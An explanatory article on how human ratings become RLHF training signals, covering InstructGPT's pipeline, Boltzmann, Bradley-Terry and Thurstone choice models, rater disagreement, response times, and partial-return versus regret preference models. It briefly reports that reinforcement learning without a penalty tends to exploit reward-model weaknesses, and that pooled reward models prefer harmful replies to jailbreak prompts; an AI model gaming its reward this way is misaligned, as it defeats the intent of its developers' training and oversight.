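# What People Are Doing When They Score an AI's Output

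## How human scores become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems produce. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write a formula for, such as kindness or clarity, because most people can still say which of two replies is kinder. The developer pays raters (also called annotators or labelers) to score or compare outputs, fits a statistical model to their answers, and then trains the AI system to produce outputs that this model scores highly.

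Fitting a model to human scores requires an assumption about how people get from what they value to the answer they give, because the developer has only the rater's click. Computer scientists have proposed several accounts of this process, and psychologists who study judgment describe it differently from any of them.

### One judgment, from the screen into training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that became standard. In one example request, a user wants five ideas for regaining enthusiasm about their career. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written. The fine-tuned model then produced several answers to each request, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them from best to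 worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

To turn these comparisons into a reward model, OpenAI took the fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer, and trained the rest to output a single number for a request and its answer. Training raised the number for answers that contractors had ranked higher and lowered it for those they had ranked lower.

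Reinforcement learning began only then. The language model received a request and wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm shifted the language model toward answers with high scores. No person looked at these answers, and the 31,000 requests used at this stage had no human labels. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the score when the language model drifted far from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that training without such a penalty tends to exploit the reward model's weaknesses and leave the answers no better.

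The method worked. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. But their judgments were noisy, and two contractors who compared the same pair of answers agreed only about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors, the models predicted those contractors' choices 72% of the time and the remaining contractors' choices 70% of the time.

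### Ratings, choices, thumbs and clips

OpenAI's contractors also gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. OpenAI used the rankings to train its models and the marks to help evaluate the finished ones. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Ratings can still be turned into comparisons. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes how the makers of the UltraFeedback dataset paired the highest-rated answer to a request with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

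Raters comparing two answers are often asked how much better one is than the other. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". In its early work on the Claude models, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so every rater had to favor one answer. Before training, though, developers commonly keep only which answer won, so a rater who found A far better and one who barely preferred it produce the same data.

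A rater giving a thumbs up or down sees only one answer, with no standard on the screen to judge it against. Because these ratings don't pair a preferred answer with a rejected one, developers who want to train on them directly need an algorithm designed for single ratings, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization.

To collect judgements of behaviour that unfolds over time, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought RLHF to modern neural networks. For each pair, the contractor marked one clip as better, called them equally good, or declared them impossible to compare, which typically took three to five seconds. The researchers counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and excluded the incomparable pairs.

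In that experiment, the simulated robot practised against the current reward model while contractors judged fresh clips of its practice and their answers updated the model. About an hour of human judgments was enough to teach the robot a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that by hand. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score directly. With a reward model, the contractors had to judge less than 1% of it.

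### Where people still do the judging

By 2026, much of a language model's training doesn't require human raters. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer against a known solution or a set of tests. For open-ended work, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have another language model score the answer on each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists both methods, along with RLHF, as the main sources of reward in current training.

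Developers still use human preferences where no automatic checker exists, above all for the quality of conversation. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained its open model, first and mainly on automatically checkable tasks, then on software engineering, and finally with RLHF to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports newly collected preference data for a successor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that crowd workers still select preferences, but does not give their share of the training signal. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data for the latest models in general is unknown.

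The term "RLHF" can be misleading, because in *Rufus-Air* (2026) it means training against an existing reward model, with no new human labels. The reward model may itself be a language model that reasons before it scores. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses one for tasks that a program cannot verify, except for research reports, which a separate AI judge scores against a rubric. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it rates and ranks them. NVIDIA trained it within the framework of HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, so people's judgments still influence the training run indirectly, through the reward model.

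Cost explains much of the shift. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human comparison at about $1.30 and a fully machine-made one at one to two cents. At equal budgets up to $1,000, models trained on machine-made comparisons always did at least as well as those trained on human ones. With $13,000 of human data, two of three models beat the best machine-trained version on helpfulness, but none did on summarization. An AI judge picked the winners, and it might favour models trained on AI-labelled data. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 helpfulness comparisons. The judge agreed with one researcher 72% of the time and the other 76%, while the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time.

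### The vocabulary, with a delivery van

The formulas for turning values into judgments come from the study of sequential decisions, whose terms are easiest to learn from a simple example. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, had people judge the driving of a delivery van on a grid of streets. In a simplified version of the task, each move costs $1 and reaching the destination earns $50.

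The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the cell the van is in. An *action* is something the driver can do in that state, such as moving one cell north. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state. The *reward function* measures how good each step is. An ordinary move has a reward of −1, and the last move has a reward of 49, which is $50 for arriving minus $1 for moving.

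*State value* is the total reward a driver can expect from a state onward, and it depends on the driver's policy. Ten moves from the destination, a driver who takes the shortest route can expect 50 − 10 = 40 dollars, while one who always adds a six-move detour can expect 34 from the same cell. Unless a source says otherwise, state value means the value under the best possible policy.

A *segment* is a short stretch of behaviour, say two moves, that a person judges. Its *partial return* is the sum of the rewards inside it, which is −2 for two ordinary moves. That sum excludes anything that happens before or after the segment.

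The experimenters know the reward function in the van task because they made it up, but in real training it exists only in the rater, if it exists at all. The developer approximates it with a reward model built from segments and human judgments of them.

The same terms apply to a chatbot in a simpler form. The request is the state and the whole answer is a single action, after which the episode ends. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that several rival accounts of human judgment give the same result when there is only one step. Their results differ over a sequence of decisions, such as a van's route or an AI agent's long attempt to repair a program.

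### Choosing the reward function that best explains the answers

The fitting step looks for the reward function that makes the raters' actual answers most probable. Suppose a rater has judged three pairs of segments. Under one candidate reward function, the probabilities of the three observed answers are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Under another, they are 0.7 each. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.43 for the first candidate and 0.34 for the second, so the first fits the answers better.

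With thousands of judgments such products become unmanageably small. Researchers therefore take the logarithm of each probability, add them up and reverse the sign. The result is the *cross-entropy loss*, and the best reward function is the one that makes it smallest:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\Big]$$

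Here $\hat r$ is the candidate reward function, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two segments, and $P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r)$ is the probability that a rater with that reward function prefers the first. The pair $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the rater chose the first segment, (0, 1) if the rater chose the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example, the losses come to 0.84 and 1.07. Giving each segment a probability of 0.5 would produce a loss of 0.69 per judgment, and a perfect prediction would produce a loss of zero.

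A reward function assigns numbers to moves, but it doesn't give the probability that a rater will prefer one clip to another. That takes another formula, the *preference model*, to get from "this move costs a dollar" to "a rater will pick the left clip with probability 0.9." Until someone chooses a preference model, the loss can't be calculated or minimized.

The assumption about what raters compare matters even in a simple case. Suppose the van is ten moves from its destination. In clip A it drives two moves closer, in clip B it drives two moves further away, and the rater picks A. Under the true reward function, each clip cost two dollars, so if raters compare only the money inside the clips, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of one half. If raters instead compare how much each clip's decisions gave up (their *regret*), the model makes A nearly certain to win, and the loss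 is close to zero. An algorithm that assumes raters compare only money can improve its fit only by abandoning the true reward function, for instance in favour of one that pays the van for every cell it moves closer to the destination.

Most developers assume that the probability of choosing one item over another rises with the difference between their values, according to a rule known as the Boltzmann model. Under this model, only the difference matters, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer changes none of the probabilities, and the data cannot determine the zero point of the scale. OpenAI had to set it by hand, and shifted its reward model so that the answers its contractors wrote scored zero on average.

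### Describing raters, wishing for better ones, and training them

People can argue for a preference model on quite different grounds, and the arguments do not substitute for one another.

The *descriptive* question, which model matches what raters do, takes data to answer. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 judgments of van segments from 50 people and compared how probable each model made those judgments. They had taught their subjects the van's costs and earnings in dollars beforehand, so unlike anyone studying a chatbot's raters, they knew what reward function the judgments ought to reflect.

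The *normative* question is which model we would want raters to follow if we could choose. "Normative" here refers to how informative the resulting answers would be, not to morality. Knox and colleagues make the question precise through *identifiability*. A model is identifiable if unlimited judgments of every possible pair of segments, all generated exactly by the model, would always be enough to work out which policies are best. A proof of identifiability depends only on the model's formula, so it would hold even if no one had ever judged that way.

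Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take up the *prescriptive* question of whether people can be brought to follow a chosen model. They tried showing raters the quantities that the model uses, training them to apply it, and wording the question differently. They have two reasons for trying to change how raters answer instead of just looking for a model that describes them better. First, people differ in ways that are hard to model, so some gap between the model and the raters will always remain. Second, even a perfect description might be awkward to compute with, in which case it could be better to have raters answer by a simpler rule.

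Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their reward function without changing the function itself. That distinction is easy to draw in a task with known dollar amounts, but much harder when a rater has just learned a new way to judge kindness, because there is no table of payments to check whether the rater still wants the same thing.

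## Choosing the better item, with noise: the Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model describes a rater who usually picks the better item but sometimes slips, and who slips more often when the items are close in value. If the options form a set $C$ and option $i$ has value $r_i$, the rater chooses it with probability

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{\beta r_j}}$$

With only two options, this simplifies to

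$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_1 - r_2)}}$$

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) calls $\beta$ a coefficient of how rational the person is. Its inverse, $1/\beta$, is called the *temperature*, a name from physics. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the best option.

When $\beta$ is 1, a rater choosing between two answers of equal value picks each one 50% of the time. If one answer is better by 1, the rater picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 2, 88% of the time. If the rater sees three answers worth 0, 1 and 2 together, the probabilities of picking them are 9%, 24% and 67%.

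Doubling every value and also doubling the temperature leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish a careful rater with mild preferences from a careless rater with strong ones. Reward models for chatbots usually leave $\beta$ out and let the learned values absorb its effect.

### Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and Luce

Psychologists began with something more flexible. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered people comparing weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. The same person often gives different answers about the same pair, so Thurstone concluded that the impression an item makes fluctuates from one look to the next. He defined his scale so that each item's impressions form a bell curve around a typical value. The better item loses whenever its impression happens to fall below its rival's:

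$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}}\right)$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the typical values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of the impressions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. In Thurstone's simplest case the spreads are equal and the correlation is zero, so the choice probability depends only on the difference in value.

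The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula in 1952 that gives each item a positive strength $\pi$ and lets item 1 win with probability $\pi_1/(\pi_1 + \pi_2)$, so an item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 three times in four. Writing $\pi = e^{\beta r}$ turns this into the two-option Boltzmann formula. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in the 1920s to rate chess players. They add that it usually fits data about as well as Thurstone's simplest case. The two curves are hard to tell apart, with a suitably stretched bell curve giving 72% and 88% where the Boltzmann model gives 73% and 88%.

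The version with many options comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from a single *choice axiom*. Under this axiom, removing some options leaves the ratios between the probabilities of the others unchanged. In the example with three answers, removing the worst one leaves 24% and 67%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 27% and 73%, which is what the formula for pairs gives for a difference of 1.

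### Two derivations

We can derive the formula by keeping Thurstone's fluctuating impressions and changing the shape of the noise. Suppose a rater's impression of item $i$ is $u_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $u_i = \beta r_i$ and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is independent across items. The rater picks whichever item makes the stronger impression. Let the noise follow the *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, where the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$.

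Item 1 wins if its impression lands at some point $x$ and the impression of item 2 lands below $x$. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second, and adding up over all $x$, gives

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{u_1 - x} \exp\left(-(e^{u_1} + e^{u_2})e^{-x}\right) dx = \frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1} + e^{u_2}}$$

Hamilton and colleagues recount one possible explanation for the Gumbel curve. Thompson and Singh proposed in 1967 that a sensation results from many small stimuli. If people respond to the average of the stimuli, their impressions follow a normal curve, which gives Thurstone's model. If they respond to the strongest stimulus, their impressions in many cases follow a Gumbel curve, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. Perhaps Bradley-Terry describes a rater who judges an essay by its most striking sentence, though few people use the model for that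 reason.

Jeon and colleagues instead argue for the model by assuming as little as possible about the person choosing. Because people have limited time and attention, Jeon and colleagues assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some amount $\epsilon$ on average. Many patterns of choice have that average shortfall, so they select the one with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, because any other would add an unjustified assumption about the person.

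The standard way to find the probabilities is to maximize $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1 and the average value being fixed. Setting the derivative for each $p_i$ to zero gives $\log p_i = \beta r_i + \text{constant}$, so $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{\beta r_i}$. The fixed average determines $\beta$, which is larger when the average is closer to the best value. With answers worth 0, 1 and 2, a $\beta$ of 1 describes someone whose choices are worth 0.42 less than the best answer on average.

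Jeon and colleagues connect this to *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. But a person's choices can be good enough on average without following the formula. Someone who never accepts the answer worth 0 and picks the other two equally often averages 1.5, while the maximum-entropy pattern with the same average picks the worst answer 12% of the time. The derivation finds the pattern that assumes the least about a person when we know only their average. It isn't evidence that people choose this way, and Luce himself doubted that maximum entropy was the right principle for choice.

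Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to a more psychological derivation. In it, a person starts out indifferent between the options and can spend only limited effort finding out which are good. Such a person does best by choosing according to the Boltzmann formula, with $\beta$ reflecting the effort available.

### What the formula commits us to

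Under the Boltzmann model each item has a single value. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and in principle each pair could have its own probability. The model has to produce all 45 probabilities from ten values, only nine of which are free because the zero point is arbitrary. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as a case the model can't represent, because no three values make each item beat the next in a circle.

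In the Boltzmann model, choice probabilities depend only on the difference in value between the items. Suppose an answer loses one point for each factual error. Then a rater should choose the answer with fewer errors 73% of the time, whether the two answers have one and two errors or twenty and twenty-one. A rater would surely notice the first difference more easily. We can fix this by subtracting fewer points for each additional error, but that changes the reward function, which matters for a system that adds up rewards over many steps.

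The model also requires preferences to be transitive. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the differences in value add up, and A must beat C 88% of the time. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for people whose choices go in a circle. He used a series of gambles running from 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00 to 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00, with each step trading a little money for slightly better odds. The odds of neighbouring gambles are so similar that a person may ignore them and take the larger prize. The odds at the two ends of the series differ too much to ignore, so the same person may choose the safer gamble there. No assignment of values to the gambles can reproduce that circle of choices.

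Tversky reported that some people did this systematically, but the finding is disputed. Birnbaum and Gutierrez note that his statistical analysis did not allow for participants having different true orders of preference (*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, 2007). Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was lacking (*Transitivity of Preferences*). Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted the kind of rule Tversky had proposed. Transitivity may therefore be one of the model's safer assumptions for a single rater.

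Luce's axiom is harder to defend. Suppose a user likes a reply in prose and a reply in bullet points equally, and picks each half the time. If we add a third reply that differs from the bulleted one by only a comma, all three have equal value, so the model gives each a probability of one third. The prose reply's share falls from a half to a third, when we would expect it to stay the same and the two bulleted replies to split the other half. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem.

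Near-copies among the options are rarely a problem when a rater compares two answers. But Jeon and colleagues also apply the formula to demonstrations, where they treat what a person did as a choice from everything the person could have done, and that set contains many near-copies. If there are a thousand slightly different slow routes and one fast one, the model can give the slow routes a higher total probability simply because there are so many of them.

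Finally, the model assumes that errors depend only on how close the items are in value. If two drafts of an email are identical except that one misspells the recipient's name, almost everyone will pick the correct one, even though the drafts may be close in value. Two quite different drafts with the same small gap in value could split raters nearly evenly. The Boltzmann model has to give both pairs the same probability of error.

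In Thurstone's full formula, the better draft's chance of winning depends on the correlation between the rater's two impressions as well as the gap between the drafts. If the gap is 0.2 and both spreads are 1, the better draft wins 56% of the time when the impressions fluctuate independently, and 92% of the time when their correlation is 0.99. Thurstone had noticed one source of such correlation. A rater in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, and the effect cancels out in the comparison.

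### When raters disagree

The accounts so far concern one person, whereas developers pool the judgments of many. Suppose three raters compare answers A, B and C, and none is in doubt. Two rank the answers A, B, C, and the third ranks them B, C, A. Over the nine pairwise judgments, A wins four times, B wins four times and C wins once.

Fitting the Boltzmann model to these judgments gives A and B exactly the same value and C a value 1.6 lower. Two of the three raters firmly prefer A to B and the third firmly prefers B, but the fitted model predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either. It would make the same prediction if all three had found A and B equally good.

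The reason is that the best-fitting values make each item's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. If raters compare every pair equally often, an item with a higher value has more predicted wins, so ranking the items by value is the same as ranking them by wins. Ranking by average wins is an old voting rule called the *Borda count*. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard preference learning follows this rule whenever the judgments depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can represent any values.

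A vote doesn't record how much something matters to each voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point each because the information is a slight nuisance, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Showing the information benefits the average user by 1.2 points, but four in five comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. They also proved that no algorithm using only comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case.

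Raters can also answer tactically. If the third rater in the earlier example truly ranked the items B, A, C, honest answers from all three raters would give A five wins and B four. By pretending to like A least, the third rater can reduce A to four wins and create a tie.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless. They used reward models to score pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments preferred the harmful reply in 4% of pairs, but it was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers. A model trained on both kinds of judgment preferred the harmful reply in 25%. To reduce this problem, they trained models that output a range of possible values for each answer,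 and scored answers by the bottom of the range. In one version, this cut the share of pairs in which the model preferred the harmful reply from 32% to 13% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

Collecting more pairwise comparisons won't necessarily reveal which raters disagree with each other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result that pairwise choices cannot identify the different types of raters behind them, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers. In 1927, Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group of judges as long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen.

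### Deciding takes time

The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of a slip but doesn't describe how the slip happens. The *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 in work on memory, describes a decision as evidence building up gradually. A tally starts at zero, and each moment adds a little noisy evidence that on average favours the better item. The person chooses the first item if the tally reaches $+a$ and the second if it reaches $-a$.

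Let $v$ be the average rate at which evidence accumulates, and let $s^2$ be the variance that the noise adds per unit of time. Then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av/s^2}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right)$$

If $v$ is proportional to the difference in value, the first equation is the Boltzmann model. Its temperature is then low for people who wait for a lot of evidence before deciding, or whose evidence has little noise.

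The second equation adds information that the choice does not contain. Suppose two raters both pick the better answer 88% of the time. One has a strong preference and decides hastily ($v = 1$, $a = 1$, with $s = 1$). The other has half the preference and twice the caution ($v = 0.5$, $a = 2$). Their choices are indistinguishable, but the second rater takes four times as long.

When their caution stays the same, raters decide faster as the gap in value widens. If an even match takes one second on average, a gap that produces 88% agreement takes about 0.76 seconds, and one that produces 98% takes 0.48. A quick answer therefore suggests a strong preference. Response times could also help interpret pooled ratings. When a group splits two to one, its members probably disagree if they all answered quickly, but are probably close to indifferent if they hesitated for a long time.

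The equation covers only the time spent deciding. Someone comparing two long chatbot answers spends much of the time reading, so a slow response may only mean that the answers were long. Response times should be more useful for short clips like the ones Christiano and colleagues used, which contractors judged in a few seconds.

### A serviceable approximation

A developer who only wants to rank answers may not need a correct theory of the rater's mind, because the Boltzmann model can order them correctly even if much of its formula is wrong. Suppose the true probability of winning rises with the difference in value, but along a different curve from the one the model assumes. A better answer still beats each rival more often than a worse answer does, so it wins more comparisons and the fitted model ranks it higher.

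Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a similar result for hidden context. If the noise from that context is independent across answers and has the same reasonably ordinary distribution for each, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Thurstone's simplest case meets this condition, but the Pell Grant example does not, because students differ far more over the grant than over most other content.

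The model is also about as simple as it could be. Hamilton and colleagues looked for the formula with the fewest arithmetic operations that gives equal items equal chances and behaves sensibly when one item is far stronger than the other. They arrived at $\pi_1/(\pi_1 + \pi_2)$.

This defence covers only the order of the answers, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them, because it maximizes an average score. Suppose one policy always writes answers worth 1, while another writes answers worth 0 and 1.8 equally often. The first policy has the higher average, 1 to 0.9. If the fitted scale stretches the top scores, so that 1.8 becomes 2.5, the second policy has the higher average, 1.25 to 1, even though the answers are still in the right order.

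## Scoring the rewards collected or the decisions made: partial return and regret

The Boltzmann model turns a difference in value into a probability, but it doesn't define a segment's value. A rater watching two clips of a delivery van could compare how much money the van made or lost in each clip, or how well it was driven. Computer scientists have built a preference model on each of these comparisons.

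### Two ways to value a segment

In the first model, the value of a segment $\sigma$ is its partial return, the sum of the rewards $r_t$ inside it:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r_t - \sum_{\sigma_2} r_t\Big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the two-option Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$. Christiano and colleagues used it for their robot and Atari clips, and *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) notes that most later work has assumed it too.

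Knox and colleagues proposed the second model in 2022. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of state $s$ under the best possible policy. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total a driver can expect after taking action $a$ in that state and then acting as well as possible. For the best action the two are equal, and for any other action $Q^*$ is lower. The regret of a segment with $n$ steps adds up these shortfalls, and raters tend to prefer the segment with less of it:

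$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big], \qquad P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

If every action has only one possible result, the task is *deterministic*, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is simply $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. The value of each state in the middle of the segment then appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels out:

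$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big]$$

A segment's regret is the best total reward available at its start, minus both the reward collected during the segment and the best total still available at its end.

In both van clips described earlier, the van starts in a cell worth $40 and spends $2. If it drives two moves closer to the destination, it ends in a cell worth $42, and the formula gives a regret of 40 − (−2 + 42) = 0. If it drives two moves away, it ends in a cell worth $38, and the regret is 40 − (−2 + 38) = 4, because each wrong move costs $1 to make and another $1 to undo. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives the same figures for a plain grid where every step costs 1.

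The partial return model predicts that raters will split evenly between the two clips, while the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers would also choose the first clip, and it is hard to imagine a rater having no preference between the two.

Their other example involves two cars. The first starts out safe and speeds toward a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. The second starts out about to hit the wall and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −1 for a scrape and −100 for a crash, the first car can no longer avoid crashing when its clip ends, and the second could not have avoided the scrape. The first clip collects 0 and the second collects −1, so the partial return model predicts that 73% of raters prefer the car that is about to crash. The first clip's regret is 100, because the car could have stayed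 safe and is now certain to crash. The second clip's regret is 0, because a scrape was the best possible result. The regret model therefore predicts that practically all raters prefer the second clip, and Knox and colleagues again expect readers to agree.

The two models differ most clearly in tasks where the reward stays constant until the end. If a chess player earns a reward only for winning, a clip of a brilliant attack and a clip of a player giving away the queen both have a partial return of zero.

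Regret does not always match intuition so well. Suppose one clip shows the van's last two moves, which earn $48, and another shows two correct moves in the middle of a long trip, which cost $2. Neither driver made a mistake, so both clips have zero regret, and the regret model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. But a rater might easily prefer the clip in which the van arrives.

### When the two models coincide

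The models make identical predictions when both segments start in the same state, every step is deterministic, and both segments run to the end of the task. No more reward can be earned after the end, so $V^*(s_n)$ is zero for both. The starting value $V^*(s_0)$ is the same for both and drops out of the comparison, which leaves only the difference in partial return.

This is why the two models make the same prediction about which of two chatbot answers to the same request a rater will prefer, if the exchange ends after one answer. Such comparisons can't show whether the rater had partial return or regret in mind. If the conversation continues, the segments stop before its end and the models' predictions can differ again.

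The two models may also differ less on longer segments, because more of those segments reach the end of the task. In simulations by Knox and colleagues with noiseless judgments, regret usually led to better policies than partial return when segments had up to four steps, but the two models performed about equally well when segments had 20.

### What unlimited judgments can reveal

Knox and colleagues argue that regret would be the better model for raters to follow because it is identifiable, meaning that unlimited judgments that follow it are enough to determine the best policies, whatever the length of the segments. The learned rewards don't have to match the true ones, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policies are best.

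The proof for regret starts from the fact that no segment can have a regret below zero, and a segment has zero regret only if every action in it is a best action. With unlimited judgments of every pair, we can find the zero-regret segments because they are the ones that never lose more than half of their comparisons. Together they contain every best action in every state, and a policy that takes only those actions is optimal. Any reward function that fits the judgments perfectly must rank the same segments highest, so it leads to the same optimal policies.

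The proof assumes that raters choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal. It doesn't require the Boltzmann formula, so it also covers raters who never make mistakes.

Partial return can fail with such raters. Knox and colleagues give two counterexamples, one that involves a gamble and one that involves no chance. To illustrate the second with made-up numbers, suppose a van can finish its trip by a toll road, which takes one step and costs $10, or by a back road, which takes two equally expensive steps. The back road is cheaper if each of its steps costs $4, but the toll road is cheaper if each costs $6. In both cases, a rater who compares single steps by partial return prefers a back-road step to the toll road, so no number of these comparisons can show which road the van should take.

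Regret-based answers would show whether each back-road step costs $4 or $6. If each costs $4, taking the toll road gives up $2, so the rater prefers the first step of the back road. If each costs $6, that first step gives up $2, so the rater prefers the toll road.

In this example, noise can make partial-return judgments reveal the cost of the back-road step. A Boltzmann rater would choose that step 99.8% of the time if it cost $4 and 98.2% if it cost $6, a difference that would show with enough answers. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that partial-return judgments with Boltzmann noise can determine the reward of every possible step. Their proof assumes that raters can compare segments of any length, including empty ones. If a rater prefers a step to nothing at all 27% of the time,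 the step's reward must be $\ln(0.27/0.73)$, or about −1.

Surprisingly, a rater who makes mistakes can therefore be more informative than one who never does. But the errors must follow the Boltzmann curve exactly, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. If the curve is wrong, the sizes inferred from it are wrong too. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise "an undesirable crutch". The result also assumes that segments can differ in length and that the developer already knows how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. If either assumption fails, even perfect Boltzmann noise can't fix the resulting problems.

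### Adding a constant to every step

Adding $c$ to the reward of every step raises the partial return of a segment with $n$ steps by $cn$. If the two segments in a pair have the same length, both returns rise by the same amount, so we cannot distinguish the new reward function from the old one, however many judgments we collect.

This is harmless if every episode has the same number of steps, because every policy's total then rises by the same amount, but it can do great harm if the agent's choices affect the episode's length.

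In the van task, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes an ordinary move from −1 to 1 and the last move from 49 to 51. Before the change, a van ten moves from its destination earned $40 by driving straight there, or −$960 if it first wandered for 1,000 extra moves. After the change, the direct route earns $60 and the wandering route earns $1,060. Longer detours now earn more, so the best policy is never to arrive. Yet a rater who judges equal-length clips by partial return would give the same answers under both reward functions.

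Regret-based judgments do change. The move into the destination has zero regret under the original rewards, but under the new ones it gives up all the money the van could have made by staying on the road, so a rater would prefer clips in which the van drives past. An algorithm that assumes raters judge by regret could therefore distinguish the two reward functions.

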